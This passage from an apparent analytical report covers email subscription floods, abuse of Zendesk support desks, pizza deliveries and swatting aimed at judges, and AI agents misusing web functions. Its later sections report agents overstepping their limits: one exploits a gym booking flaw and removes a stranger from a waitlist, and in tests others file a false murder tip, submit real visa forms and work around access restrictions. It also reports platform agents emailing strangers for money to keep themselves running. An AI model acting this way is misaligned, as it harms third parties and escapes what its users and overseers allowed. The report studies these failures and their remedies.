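The price of an email flood would deter few people with a grudge. In 2017, Angwin found floods advertised at $5 per 1,000 emails, and Payer and Wüest found prices between $1 and $10 per 1,000 at the four services they compared. At one service, order numbers rose by 17,323 in 767 hours, or about 540 a day, though some of those orders may have been free trials. Sellers also exaggerated how many emails would get through. They typically claimed that filters caught less than 0.1 percent of their messages, but when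 Payer and Wüest used one service's free trial to flood their own mailboxes, only 21 percent of the emails reached the inbox in one test and 24 percent in another.

### The cost of clearing a mailbox

Payer and Wüest's cost example, in which 1,000 emails take 113 minutes to clear, comes down to an average of 6.8 seconds per message:

0.8 × 1 second to delete + 0.2 × 30 seconds to unsubscribe = 6.8 seconds

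The table applies their assumptions to the floods they measured, using a wage of $20 an hour and the lowest price they found, $1 per 1,000 emails.

| Flood | Emails | Time to clear | Cost of labour | Price of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer and Wüest's example | 1,000 | 1 h 53 min | $38 | $1 |
| Average wave | 1,957 | 3 h 42 min | $74 | $2 |
| Largest wave | 4,847 | 9 h 9 min | $183 | $5 |

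The average flood takes up about half a working day and the largest takes more than a full one, similar to what Krebs reported in 2016. The target's cost is 38 times the attacker's in every row because both costs are proportional to the number of emails. At the highest price, $10 per 1,000, the ratio falls to about four. A director's time, however, costs a company far more than $20 an hour.

The clean-up cost depends mostly on how many messages the target must unsubscribe from. If every relay used confirmed opt-in and sent no reminders, the target could delete all 1,000 messages in about 17 minutes, for less than $6. Confirmed opt-in would not prevent the flood, but it would cut the clean-up cost in this example by about 85 percent.

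Unsubscribing may also take longer than the example assumes. In the floods that Payer and Wüest examined, only 34 percent of the emails had an unsubscribe link in the header, which mail programs read automatically, and 16 percent supported unsubscribing with one click. Many of the others were account notices, which usually offer no such link. Some newsletters required the target to solve a CAPTCHA, create an account or answer questions to unsubscribe, and some kept arriving anyway. Many were in languages the target might not read.

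### What Payer and Wüest found about agents

Payer and Wüest tested an agent on newsletter forms but do not report its success rate or how many forms it filled in. The test shows that an agent can fill in such forms, but not that it would do so more cheaply or reliably than the scripts attackers already have. They had seen no sign of attackers using such agents.

They forecast that agents would be useful to attackers in a more limited way, by helping to keep lists of sign-up forms up to date. They also forecast that CAPTCHAs would continue to become less effective as AI improved.

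The same ability could help targets. Payer and Wüest tested whether early browser agents could unsubscribe from unwanted newsletters, and the agents succeeded less than half the time. They considered more recent agents more promising. By the arithmetic above, an agent that unsubscribed reliably would save the target most of the work. But it would have to tell unwanted newsletters from wanted ones, and it could do nothing about account notices that have no unsubscribe function.

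### The Zendesk floods

In October 2025 Krebs's mailbox filled up again, this time with messages from customer support departments. Many businesses run their support desks on software from Zendesk. When somebody fills in a support form, the software opens a case, or ticket, and can automatically email a confirmation. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that thousands of these confirmations arrived within a few hours from hundreds of businesses, including a newspaper, a dating app and several technology companies.

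Unlike newsletters, the confirmations repeated the subject line that the requester had typed, so the attackers could write to Krebs in the name of well-known companies. They used some subject lines to warn of a supposed police investigation into his website and others to insult him. The emails came from the companies' own domains, and a reply would have gone to their support staff.

The attack depended on how each business had set up its support desk. Zendesk let businesses accept requests from anyone, without checking that the email address belonged to the person who entered it. If a business had also turned on automatic confirmations, Zendesk's software sent one to whatever address was in the form. Zendesk's spokeswoman, Carolyn Camoens, said that the company recommended accepting requests only from verified users, but that some businesses preferred to let people write in anonymously. That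 preference is reasonable, since a customer who cannot log in may be the one who most needs help.

Zendesk's existing rate limits did not stop the flood. Camoens said the attackers had used Zendesk's systems in a "distributed, many-against-one manner". Rossow's calculation for NTP servers had shown the same weakness in limits set for each relay. Unlike the NTP servers, the support desks all ran on one company's platform, so Zendesk could count the confirmations they sent to a single address.

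At first Zendesk left its customers to fix the problem. In an advisory, it described the problem as a possible side effect of letting unverified people submit requests, and "not a Zendesk vulnerability". It recommended that businesses accept requests only from users they had added, and remove the parts of the automatic reply that repeated the requester's text. A business that followed this advice would lose some convenience, mostly for the benefit of strangers, though it would also help protect its own name. The advice evidently did not reach or persuade enough businesses.

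A much wider wave followed in January 2026. Some people received more than 1,000 emails, according to Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* (2026). The subject lines included false legal demands, free offers and thanks for purchases that nobody had made. There were no reports of harmful links or scam phone numbers, and the links Malwarebytes saw led to the real companies' support pages. Malwarebytes did not know the attackers' motive, but suggested that they might be running a test, hold a grudge against Zendesk or simply enjoy causing disruption. Paubox quoted a message in which one affected business told recipients that there was no cause for concern.

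Zendesk said it had introduced closer monitoring and new limits, according to TechRadar's *Zendesk tickets hijacked in massive spam campaign*. But the floods returned in February, as TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users* reported. Recipients reported hundreds of messages, many asking them to activate accounts they had never requested, according to SC Media. Like the confirmation requests of 2016, these emails served a security purpose but were a nuisance in bulk.

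### Zendesk changes the default

On 26 February 2026, Zendesk announced that it would verify the email address behind every anonymous request (Zendesk, 2026). Its software would hold each request and send a verification email. The ticket would open, and the usual automatic replies would go out, only after the recipient clicked the link or support staff released the request by hand. The company planned to switch this on for its customers in stages from 10 March. It described rate limits and detection as helpful, but verification as more reliable.

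Many customers were furious. A user called Tommy12 (2026), in *Verification for anonymous help center requests*, a thread on Zendesk's forum, asked for a way to turn the function off, and dozens of others joined in. They complained that they had about a week's notice and that their customers would overlook the extra email. Some handled requests with legal deadlines and feared losing them among the unverified ones. Others ran support desks for their own employees and had never had a spam problem. One customer in the financial sector objected that it would now have to ask people to click on links in unexpected emails, which it taught them not to do. An email provider pointed out that some people write to it because they cannot get into their email.

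On 6 March a Zendesk product manager apologised for the short notice and extended the schedule, but said that customers would not be able to opt out permanently. In the forum thread, he called verification "the surest way to stop mail relay attacks". He also said it would protect Zendesk's ability to deliver email, because every customer would suffer if mail providers came to treat its servers as a source of spam. But on 19 March Zendesk added a setting that let customers turn verification off. The same manager wrote in the thread that verification was not Zendesk's preferred method, and that he hoped limits and better detection would stop the attacks without it. Zendesk reserved the right to switch verification back on for a customer if attackers were using that customer's support desk.

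Email verification thus became a default that customers could turn off. Some announced the requirement to their users, including Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, an American university, in *Zendesk ticketing system requiring email verification effective 03/09/2026* (2026), and the technology distributor TD SYNNEX, in *Email Verification is Required for Anonymous Web Requests* (2026). The university's notice took effect before the opt-out existed, so it does not show whether the university would have kept verification on. Zendesk has not published how many customers turned it off.

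Verification stops the attackers' own words from reaching targets, because the verification email has a standard text and the subject line stays with the suspended request. It does not reduce the number of messages. Zendesk sends a new verification email for every anonymous request, even to an address that somebody has already verified, so the amplification factor is still one email per request. A flood of verification emails would be less frightening than a flood of false police notices, but it could still overwhelm a mailbox.

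To reduce the number of false requests, Zendesk also limited how many welcome emails its systems would send. Between 31 March and 16 April, according to its announcement, it added checks for automated visitors to all its registration and password-reset pages. No further wave as large as January's seems to have been reported by early December 2026. That is encouraging, but the verification, the email limits and the bot checks were all introduced within a few months, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. Nobody knows what the attackers wanted, so they may also have stopped for unrelated reasons.

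### One platform and thousands of separate sites

Zendesk started changing its default about five months after the first flood that Krebs reported, and took about two months to apply the change. Businesses got the safer setting without doing anything, so Zendesk did not have to find the owner of each support desk or persuade them to act. The new router default of 1999 worked the same way, but it reached only new or updated equipment, whereas Zendesk could change the software its existing customers were already using.

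Newsletters and small websites have no such common owner. Payer and Wüest found that 16 percent of the sending domains in their data ran WordPress, and no other website program accounted for more than 6 percent. Even if WordPress changed its default and every site installed the update, about five-sixths of the domains would be unaffected. By 2017, WordPress users had been asking for better protection against automated registrations for nearly a decade, without success. Some website owners also have a reason to resist such protection, because they measure success by the number of people who sign up.

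However, separately owned sites often send their mail through the same few companies. *Subscription Bombing Feeds Fake IT Helpdesk Calls on Teams* (Touil, 2026) reports that most of the flood mail Fortra saw came through a handful of large bulk email services. Such a service can see when many of its clients ask it to email the same stranger within an hour. During the ProPublica attack, one Polish service, GetResponse, noticed the flood and stopped sending confirmation emails to the reporters. Messages kept coming from everywhere else, so stopping such a flood would require several large services to share what they see during the attack. In 2016, large services began sharing this information only after Spamhaus had blocked their mail.

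## Deliveries, bookings and emergency calls made in someone else's name

A false order or emergency call can bring people to the target's door, whereas newsletters and support desks can only send messages. A restaurant sends a driver, and an emergency dispatcher may send armed police. One such visit can frighten the target more than a large number of unwanted newsletters.

### Pizza deliveries to judges' homes

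In late February 2025, federal judges in the United States began to receive pizzas they had not ordered. That May, Hawkins reported in the Washington Post that many of these judges were hearing lawsuits against the Trump administration's policies, and that some pizzas had gone to their relatives. The practice became known as pizza doxing, after "doxing", the malicious publication of somebody's private details.

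Some of the orders were in the name of Daniel Anderl, the son of the New Jersey judge Esther Salas. In July 2020 a lawyer with a grudge against Salas came to her home posing as a delivery driver, killed Anderl, who was 20, and wounded her husband. An unexpected delivery in Anderl's name is therefore a reminder of how he was killed. IBTimes UK's *We Know Where You Live* describes both the killing and the later deliveries.

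The US Marshals Service, which protects federal judges, has given the most precise count. In May 2025 it told Salas of 103 deliveries, 20 of them in her son's name, according to NBC News' *Judges who ruled against Trump*. It has since told her of more, but she would not say how many. Judges told Hawkins that the total might be in the hundreds. Some reports mention only about two dozen deliveries, which seems to be the number in her son's name. Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, knew of more than 50 judges who had received pizzas, not counting their families.

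In a letter of 10 June 2025, Senator Dick Durbin (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed seven states and Washington, D.C., where judges had received orders in Anderl's name. The family of the Supreme Court justice Amy Coney Barrett had reportedly received pizzas too. State judges were also targets, but they do not have access to the Marshals Service (WLRN, 2025), so its figures probably omit most of them. Salas said that Colorado's chief justice had received so many pizzas that she had stopped counting.

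### What the judges took the deliveries to mean

After a television station picked up an article in which Lasnik criticised attacks on judges, he and his two adult children, who live in different cities, all received pizzas in Anderl's name. Lasnik told a reporter that he took the deliveries to mean "we know where you live, we know where your kids live", and that they could end up dead like Anderl, according to Fortune (2025). Salas called the deliveries "psychological warfare". PBS reported that Chief Judge John McConnell of Rhode Island counted his own delivery among several death threats.

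The judges had reason to see the pizzas as threats rather than deliveries to the wrong address. Stephen Bough, a federal judge in Kansas City, ruled against the administration in April 2025 and then received pizzas at one and two in the morning. His daughter, 800 miles away in Atlanta, also received one. The Las Vegas judge Richard Boulware told a conference that rising threats had put judges in a "dark space", and a pizza came to his family the same night, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges Mull ‘Extraordinary Times’ Over Threats, Trump Era*. The restaurants would have had no reason to know about the ruling, the speech or the pizza sent to another city.

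Security analysts quoted in CBS News' *Federal judges targeted nationwide by "pizza doxxings"* warned that a delivery could also draw a judge to the door and confirm the address for a later attack. No published account links any of the pizzas to such an attack. Some senders had outdated addresses, since the orders meant for Salas herself went to places where she no longer lived.

The pizzas also came while explicit threats were increasing, which gave judges good reason to take an anonymous delivery seriously. Durbin's letter cites figures showing that 80 judges received threats in the five months before 1 March 2025 and 162 in the following six weeks, a rise from about four judges a week to 27.

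### Who bore the cost

A restaurant may lose the price of the food and a driver's time, but the harm to judges, their families and the public was much greater. Bough notified the Marshals, who arranged more patrols with the local police, and he worked with his homeowners' association on security. Other judges who had received threats of various kinds improved their alarm systems, changed their routes to work, asked relatives to post less online or, in one case, moved house.

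By May 2026, 93 judges needed extra security because of high-profile cases, up from 67 in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Report Increased Security Needs Due to Rising Threats* (2026). Thanawala's *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* describes judges who hired private guards. Nobody can say how much of the security spending was due to pizza deliveries, because many of the same judges also received threatening messages and calls.

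Intimidation can also affect the courts' work. *Studies reveal that US judge pondered changing ruling in response to threats* (So, 2026) summarises two studies by legal scholars, in which one judge admitted considering a different decision to protect their family. The judge was responding to threats in general, and admitted only to considering a different decision. But according to FindLaw, Barrett told members of Congress that she regarded the deliveries as deliberate attempts to influence judges.

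### The search for the senders

In March 2025 the Marshals' office in the Southern District of New York wrote in a memo that the deliveries appeared to be connected to high-profile cases. Durbin wrote to the attorney general and the director of the FBI on 6 May to ask for an investigation, and complained in his June letter that neither had replied. In November the Office of Senator Whitehouse (2025) asked whether the Marshals were investigating vigorously or holding back for political reasons.

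The Marshals' director, Gadyaces Serralta, said in March 2026 that the investigation was still open and that the FBI and CIA had helped. He told The Washington Times (2026) that he was "very satisfied with the progress", but he named no suspects. Salas said that the attorney general and her deputy had never stood at a podium and promised to prosecute those responsible, and that their silence "says a lot".

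The CIA's involvement fits with a suspicion that some senders were abroad. Three sources told NBC News that the Marshals suspected foreign involvement, and two judges said the Marshals had told them so without naming a country. Ron Zayas, whose company Ironwall removes judges' personal details from websites, said its own investigation had found signs of groups sympathetic to Russia. He thought the deliveries may have started domestically and foreign groups may have joined in soon afterwards. He acknowledged that Ironwall, which also sells protection against this kind of threat, had not established a definite link to Russia. The Marshals would not comment on the theory.

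In 2022, Congress had already passed a privacy law named after Anderl that lets federal judges have personal details removed from websites and sue sites that refuse. By the summer of 2025, more than 60 judges who had ruled against the administration were receiving enhanced help with removing their details, according to a news story reproduced in University of Wisconsin Law School's *Judges who rule against Trump are getting ‘pizza doxings’* (2025). Removing an address makes it harder to find but does not delete copies that other people have already made.

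In November 2025 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a national record of threats against federal and state judges, according to Straight Arrow News' *From pizza intimidation to murder attempts, American judges are under attack*. Such a record could reveal links between deliveries when each restaurant or local police force sees only one of them.

As of early December 2026, the authorities do not appear to have publicly identified or charged anyone over the federal deliveries. They did identify a man in a separate case in Florida. On 4 and 5 March 2026, the 49-year-old ordered pizzas online for the homes of two state judges in Hillsborough County, using the judges' names and contact details. The orders came to $381.70 and $252.88. One of the judges had an injunction hearing on the day of the first order. Neither order reached a judge's door, according to Hoodline's *Pizza Prank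 From Hell Nets Plant City Man Nearly 2 Years* (2026), which draws on reports by the Tampa Bay Times and the Florida Bar.

Investigators used subpoenas to trace both orders to the man's home internet connection. Prosecutors charged him with two felony counts of fraudulent use of personal information. He admitted placing the orders, and in May a court sentenced him to nearly two years in prison. Because the charge concerned his use of the judges' details, prosecutors did not have to show that sending a pizza is a threat.

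### False emergency calls

Swatting means reporting a false emergency so that police rush to somebody's home. The name comes from SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that American police send to hostage-takings and shootings. The dispatcher who passes the report to police has very little time to decide whether it is true.

On 23 January 2025, the Seattle judge John Coughenour blocked President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. Within days, a caller told the sheriff's department that he had murdered his wife and barricaded himself in the house. Coughenour was at home with his wife when the doorbell rang and he found armed deputies outside, according to CBS News' *White House says it's "deeply unserious" to suggest Trump comments on judges*. *‘It’s just so disgusting’* (Goldstein-Street, 2025) reports that the police had their guns drawn. The next day, someone falsely reported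 a bomb at the house.

The officers quickly realised that both reports were false, and nobody was hurt. But Coughenour, who was 84, fetched a gun he had stored at the courthouse years earlier and took it home for protection. This is understandable, but it could make another false call more dangerous, because officers expecting a murderer might find an armed man at the door.

An earlier swatting call, in December 2017, led to a death. Tyler Barriss, who was in Los Angeles, phoned the authorities in Wichita, Kansas, and claimed to have shot his father and taken relatives hostage. The call stemmed from a quarrel between two online game players, one of whom had given the other an old address. Andrew Finch, who lived there and had no part in the quarrel, came to the door, and a police officer shot and killed him. Barriss had talked about the call online, and police arrested him the next day. In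 2019 a federal court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for this call and dozens of other false reports and threats.

Alan Filion, a teenager in California, made more than 375 false reports and threats between August 2022 and January 2024. He targeted schools, places of worship, officials and private individuals across the United States, and advertised the calls as a paid service. Investigators in Florida, with help from the FBI, connected him to a threat against a mosque there, and police arrested him in January 2024. In February 2025, a federal court sentenced him to four years in prison.

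Even Filion averaged only about 22 calls a month. The email floods that Payer and Wüest measured averaged more messages per minute than he made calls per month. But each of his calls could occupy a whole police force for hours or empty a school.

A dispatcher cannot wait for confirmation before sending the police, as a newsletter service can before adding a subscriber, because the people in the house may be unable to answer. The dispatcher can, however, phone the house while officers are on their way. Some American police departments also let people who fear swatting register their address. Officers still respond to calls about a registered address, but they know the report may be false and have a reason to approach more cautiously. The register is a list of vulnerable people's homes, so the police must keep it secure.

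### False orders and reservations

False orders and bookings can also target the business that receives them. In 2016 police in Sebastian, Florida, accused a man of calling numerous pizza restaurants over about three weeks. He ordered food and refused to pay, sent drivers to the wrong places, and sometimes called only to criticise the food, according to Fortune (2016). The police believed he mostly wanted to haggle over the price or quality.

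Prosecutors charged the man with four counts of making harassing phone calls and three of petty theft, which in Florida then meant goods worth less than $300, so the direct losses were probably no more than several hundred dollars. A judge ordered him to stop calling local pizza restaurants for deliveries. Such a ban is easier to enforce on phone orders in a small town, where staff may recognise the caller's voice, than on orders placed through a website.

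A false reservation can cost a business the sale of a table or room. If a restaurant holds a table for eight on a busy evening and nobody comes, it may lose $400 in sales at $50 a head, although it saves some of the food. A hotel that turns away other guests cannot sell the room for that night later. If the booking is in a real person's name, that person may also get confirmation messages, phone calls or a demand for a cancellation fee.

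Businesses commonly require deposits to protect themselves against false bookings, especially for large groups. A deposit covers some of the loss and makes a false booking more expensive. It does less to protect a person from unwanted deliveries, because a driver will still come to the door if the sender has paid. However, the payment or an account that the business has verified may leave a record for investigators.

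Calling the recipient before the driver leaves would protect the target better. The Florida order of 5 March 2026 included the judge's home phone number, so the restaurant could have checked with the judge. But if the sender gives a different number, the call goes to the wrong person. Calling also takes staff time and spoils the surprise when food is a gift, as it often is between friends. A restaurant that has never had a false order has little reason to accept these drawbacks, just as newsletter owners were reluctant to make signing up harder.

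### Why limits on volume miss these cases

The 103 deliveries that the Marshals reported in May 2025 arrived over roughly ten weeks, or about ten a week across several states. That number would not stand out among a large pizza chain's normal orders. A rate limit on each address would not have helped much, because the first delivery is enough to show that a stranger knows where the target lives. There is also no amplification to reduce, since each order produces only one delivery.

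A business could still look for patterns that do not depend on volume. Once the Marshals knew that senders were using Anderl's name, for instance, a delivery company could have held any order in that name until staff had spoken to the recipient, which would have delayed very few real customers. But somebody must recognise the pattern and tell the company, and the sender's next order may not fit it. For a first delivery, the remaining defences are to keep the target's address private, to ask the recipient before sending anyone, and to find the sender afterwards.

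As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI agent placing such orders or emergency calls to harass somebody. People were responsible for the solved cases described here. The senders of the federal judges' pizzas remain unknown, but nothing published suggests that an agent was involved. An agent that went beyond its instructions made a booking at an Australian gym, but not to harass anyone. Somebody who wants to send one pizza or make one false call has little need for an agent, since either takes only a few minutes by hand.

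## A gym booking and a police tip: two agents acting beyond their instructions

In 2026, two AI agents misused ordinary web functions although nobody had asked them to harm anyone. One took a stranger off the waiting list for a gym class in Melbourne, and the other sent a false tip about a murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Both ran on versions of Anthropic's Claude models, the first for a private user and the second for Anthropic itself.

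### A place in a pilates class

The Melbourne user, who worked in AI, wanted to get into a pilates class that was often full. He gave the task to OpenClaw, the program that had flooded Chris Boyd's contacts with messages. OpenClaw lets people chat with an agent through WhatsApp and have it do tasks online, and the user had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* (Tidy, 2026) reports that the agent used the model Claude Opus 4.6 and that the incident happened in April, about four months before it became widely known.

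According to *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026), the agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and booked its user into classes months in advance, which the gym's rules did not allow. When the agent told him what it had done, he asked whether it could also move him up the waiting list for an upcoming class, where he was fourth. It replied that it had removed the person in first place, so he was now third. It described the removal as a test of whether the system would allow it. The removal worked because the system did not properly check who was entitled to make such a change.

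"Can you move me up the list?" may be a polite order or a question about what is possible. A receptionist could take it either way but would know not to take another customer off the list, and few people would think to mention that when asking. The user said he had never meant for anyone to lose a place. He gained little, since he was still third, while the stranger had been next in line for the class.

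The user asked the agent to reverse the removal, but it could not, most likely because the flaw let it remove other customers but not add them. Even if it had added the person again, the system might have put them at the back of the queue. The agent had tried the removal on a real customer before finding out whether it could undo it. He then told the agent to write a security report and alert the gym's owners, who could presumably correct the list by hand.

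This account relies on the user's word and on messages he said the agent had sent him. He later deleted his blog post without explaining why and declined an interview with the BBC, where Tidy works. Some readers suspected that AI had written the post, though someone who lets an agent manage his email might also let one write his blog. Sharma calls the case Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack, but Tidy says it does not count as a serious one.

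### The Australian Signals Directorate's advice

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency for cyber security and electronic intelligence, published a notice on 11 August, a day after the broadcaster ABC reported the case. The notice relies on the ABC's report, so it does not independently confirm what happened. ASD (2026) classed the removal as "specification gaming", which means finding a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. It listed factors that make this more likely, including ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and an agent's ability to exploit weaknesses in software.

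ASD advised people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access. The advice about low-risk tasks would probably not have helped in the gym case, because booking a class sounds low-risk. The risk came from what the agent could do to other customers, which the user had no reason to expect.

Its other main recommendation was that a person should review and approve an agent's actions, especially when the agent deals with outside services or other users. This would have worked if the agent's request had made clear that it was about to remove somebody. But a user who has to approve every click saves little effort by using an agent, and people tend to stop reading frequent requests. Asking for approval only before changes that affect other people would be less tiresome, but the agent would have to recognise those changes, and in this case it seems to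 have treated one as a test.

ASD recommended that businesses check their software for weaknesses and make users prove who they are. A proper check on who could change a booking would have stopped the agent, whatever its user had asked for. A person could have used the same flaw, but few people who want a place in a pilates class would look for one. ASD warned that agents might find and exploit such weaknesses "at speed and scale". A small gym that had relied on its customers not to look for flaws or exploit them now has more reason to fix its software.

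### A tip about an unsolved murder

On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a website the Philadelphia police use to collect tips about open homicide cases. The agent filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about one of the murders listed there, although it had none.

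A company can produce many realistic tasks this way because nobody has to write them by hand. On a shop's page, an agent might invent the task of finding the cheapest lamp, which changes nothing at the shop, but on a page for collecting tips, the obvious task is to send one. If nobody has checked the pages beforehand, the agent needs a firm rule against submitting forms, or software that blocks it from submitting them.

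Unlike the gym's booking system, the police form had no reported flaw. The police intended it to accept tips from anybody, and the agent sent one, so better security of the kind ASD recommended would have made little difference. The police could require tipsters to log in or prove their identity, but this might put off a witness who is afraid of the killer. Zendesk's customers had a similar reason for accepting support requests from people who could not log in.

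The tip did not reach investigators. After Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, they found it in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. Detectives therefore spent no time on it, but the filter may have caught it for reasons unrelated to AI. A stricter filter would also risk discarding a vague but honest message from a real witness. Staff who read a tip like this cannot tell from the text that it came from a test, because the agent wrote it as a person with information might.

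A false tip is less dangerous than a swatting call, since detectives working on an old case have time to check it. They may still spend hours checking, or raise a family's hopes for nothing. The police said in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. According to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), they also complained that Anthropic had not told them for months. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that when Anthropic contacted the police, it said it would soon publish an account of this and other unintended behaviour.

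### Visa applications from a test

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, divides the incidents into four groups. In one group, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In the other three, it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. The report does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

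The Associated Press describes a second case from the report, in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before that step. The website was probably the US State Department's. *Exclusive: Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a department official as saying that an Anthropic test model had sent 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems.

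Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, adds that the applications were incomplete and that the agents sent them after their practice environments had failed to load. A practice environment is a stand-in, such as a copy of a website, where an agent can submit forms without affecting anyone. If Cross is right, the agents used the real website when the practice version was unavailable. However, Cross writes for a small AI news site, and the State Department's published account does not discuss the cause.

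Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the incidents in its cybersecurity tests that it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. The White House reacted more strongly. Its Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump set up on 4 October, spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. It told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any damage, and said this was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies, and says the visa applications prompted it. Curi and colleagues point out that the task force did not say what would happen to companies that did not comply.

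"Fraudulent" usually implies an intention to deceive, and nobody has shown that Anthropic meant to send these forms. But "minimal" describes only the forms' effects after they arrived. The police tip did little damage because a filter stopped it, and the visa applications did little because the department did not process them. Anthropic controlled neither safeguard, so the low impact is weak evidence that its own precautions were adequate.

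### Persistence and literal obedience

According to the Associated Press, Anthropic described most of the incidents as forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The visa applications fit this description if the practice websites had failed to load. The first part of the gym case also fits, since the rules did not yet allow the agent to book the class. The agent searching for Canadian divorce records behaved similarly.

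The police tip fits less well, because no published account mentions an obstacle that the agent had to get around. ASD's definition of specification gaming fits better, since the agent had to perform a task on a web page and did so in a way that met the literal wording of the task but that Anthropic did not want.

Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior". Training a model to stop when it meets a restriction may help with persistence. But an agent that has met no restriction also needs to recognise that it shouldn't submit a tip about a murder as a practice exercise, and that somebody will have to deal with the tip.

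In the removal at the gym, the agent both worked around a rule that protected other customers and took a loosely worded question as permission to do so. Its user also stood to benefit, which gave the agent a motive it would not have in a test.

### How long the mistakes went unnoticed

The people affected had not agreed to take part in an experiment and could not have told the agent to stop. The gym customer had only joined a waiting list, and the Philadelphia police had only put a form online. A user who gets a bad result can correct his agent or stop using it, but a stranger may not even learn that an agent was involved.

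| Incident | Date | Who noticed, and when | When the organisation heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the gym's waiting list | April | The user, when the agent told him | Unclear; the user told the agent to alert the owners |
| Tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic, in late September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, in late September | 8 October |

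The White House task force gave the late-September date for the incidents as a group. The police heard about the tip after 81 days, and the State Department about the first visa application after more than four months. Most of the delay came before Anthropic had noticed anything. Anthropic then took roughly one to two weeks to contact the police.

If Anthropic had noticed the application in May or the tip in July, it might have prevented the 19 applications in August. By the end of July, the company had published its first report on the cybersecurity incidents, so it knew that tests could affect real organisations. The team that ran those tests may have had little contact with the people who had agents filling in forms, which could explain why the problem continued.

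Such a mistake may also be hard to find. A submitted form can look like a success in test results because the agent completed its task, so a reviewer has to check whether the form went to a real organisation. Anthropic had the records because it was both the operator and the model vendor. The police had only a message with a spam label and no sign that it came from an AI company, and it is much harder to link an agent's action to an operator when the operator is unknown.

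In the gym case, the user found out within one exchange of messages because the agent told him what it had done. This disclosure was useful, but it came after the removal. Its usefulness also depended on the user's willingness to speak up, and a less scrupulous user might have been pleased to move from fourth to third.

The police received one tip and the State Department received 20 applications over several months, not enough to amount to a flood or a campaign. Nobody chose the targets out of malice; the police page came up at random, and the gym customer happened to be first on the list. Two incidents are too few to establish how often agents behave this way or whether Claude is worse than other models. OpenAI and Meta have reported that their own models attacked outside companies during tests. A company that looks for and publishes such mistakes will also appear to have more of them.

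### Cutting off the live internet

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) and *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) both report that Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An agent without a connection cannot send a tip to the police even if it misunderstands its task, so this is a stronger protection than an instruction or a change in training, which both depend on the model's judgment.

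Testing agents on copies of websites is less realistic than testing them on live ones. The copies take work to build and may lack the odd forms and error messages that agents encounter on the real internet. A company that tests only on copies may not discover some mistakes until its customers do. It could reduce this problem by letting agents read live pages while blocking anything they try to send, though some websites cannot be tested properly that way.

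The suspension also covers only Anthropic's own evaluations. The gym user's agent needed the live internet to book a class, as do most agents that people use for errands. For these agents, protection has to come from the model's behaviour, the software around it, the user's approval or the website. A model that refuses to help with harassment in tests could still make either mistake.

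## iLands: unsolicited email from an agent platform

In August and September 2026, journalists, academics and small software companies received emails from AI agents that offered to work for them or asked for money. One professor received about 40 emails in a week. Most of the reported emails came from iLands, a platform where people create agents and leave them to earn money for their own upkeep. Nobody is known to have told the agents to contact these people.

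### How iLands agents pay for their computing

The startup PawLogic launched iLands on 26 July 2026. Its press release, *iLands launches* (2026), described agents that remember earlier jobs, keep what they earn, and can work for people or hire one another. Each agent has a balance of tokens, the platform's internal currency. It spends tokens whenever it reasons, communicates or uses a tool, and goes dormant when it runs out.

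PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, posted figures on X, and the writer Ernie Smith (2026) shared the post on Mastodon. About 1,000 tokens pay for $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend an average of about 230 a day, so an agent that earns nothing lasts between 13 and 43 days. Tang counted more than 27,000 agents, 173 of them dormant, and said PawLogic was still covering much of the cost. At the average rate, the agents together used about $6,200 of computing a day. They would have needed about 310 jobs a day at $20 each to pay for that themselves.

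Agents can sell services on the platform, but they may find few buyers there. Kgomo notes that, according to iLands' documentation, agents with the necessary permissions can also have their own email addresses, search the web and contact people. Writing to strangers is an obvious next step for an agent without buyers. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that one agent, Yun, told the technology site Futurism that its listing had attracted no orders in 26 days and that looking for work was "a survival mechanic for me". A single $20 job would keep an average agent running for nearly three months if the whole fee went into tokens.

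Some users also objected to the pressure on agents. In an undated *Petition for Meaningful Changes to iLands*, they asked the company to review the systems that made it hard for agents to stay active and to let agents take part without heavy spending. These changes might also reduce the emails, since an agent with a secure balance needs outside customers less.

### Who received the emails

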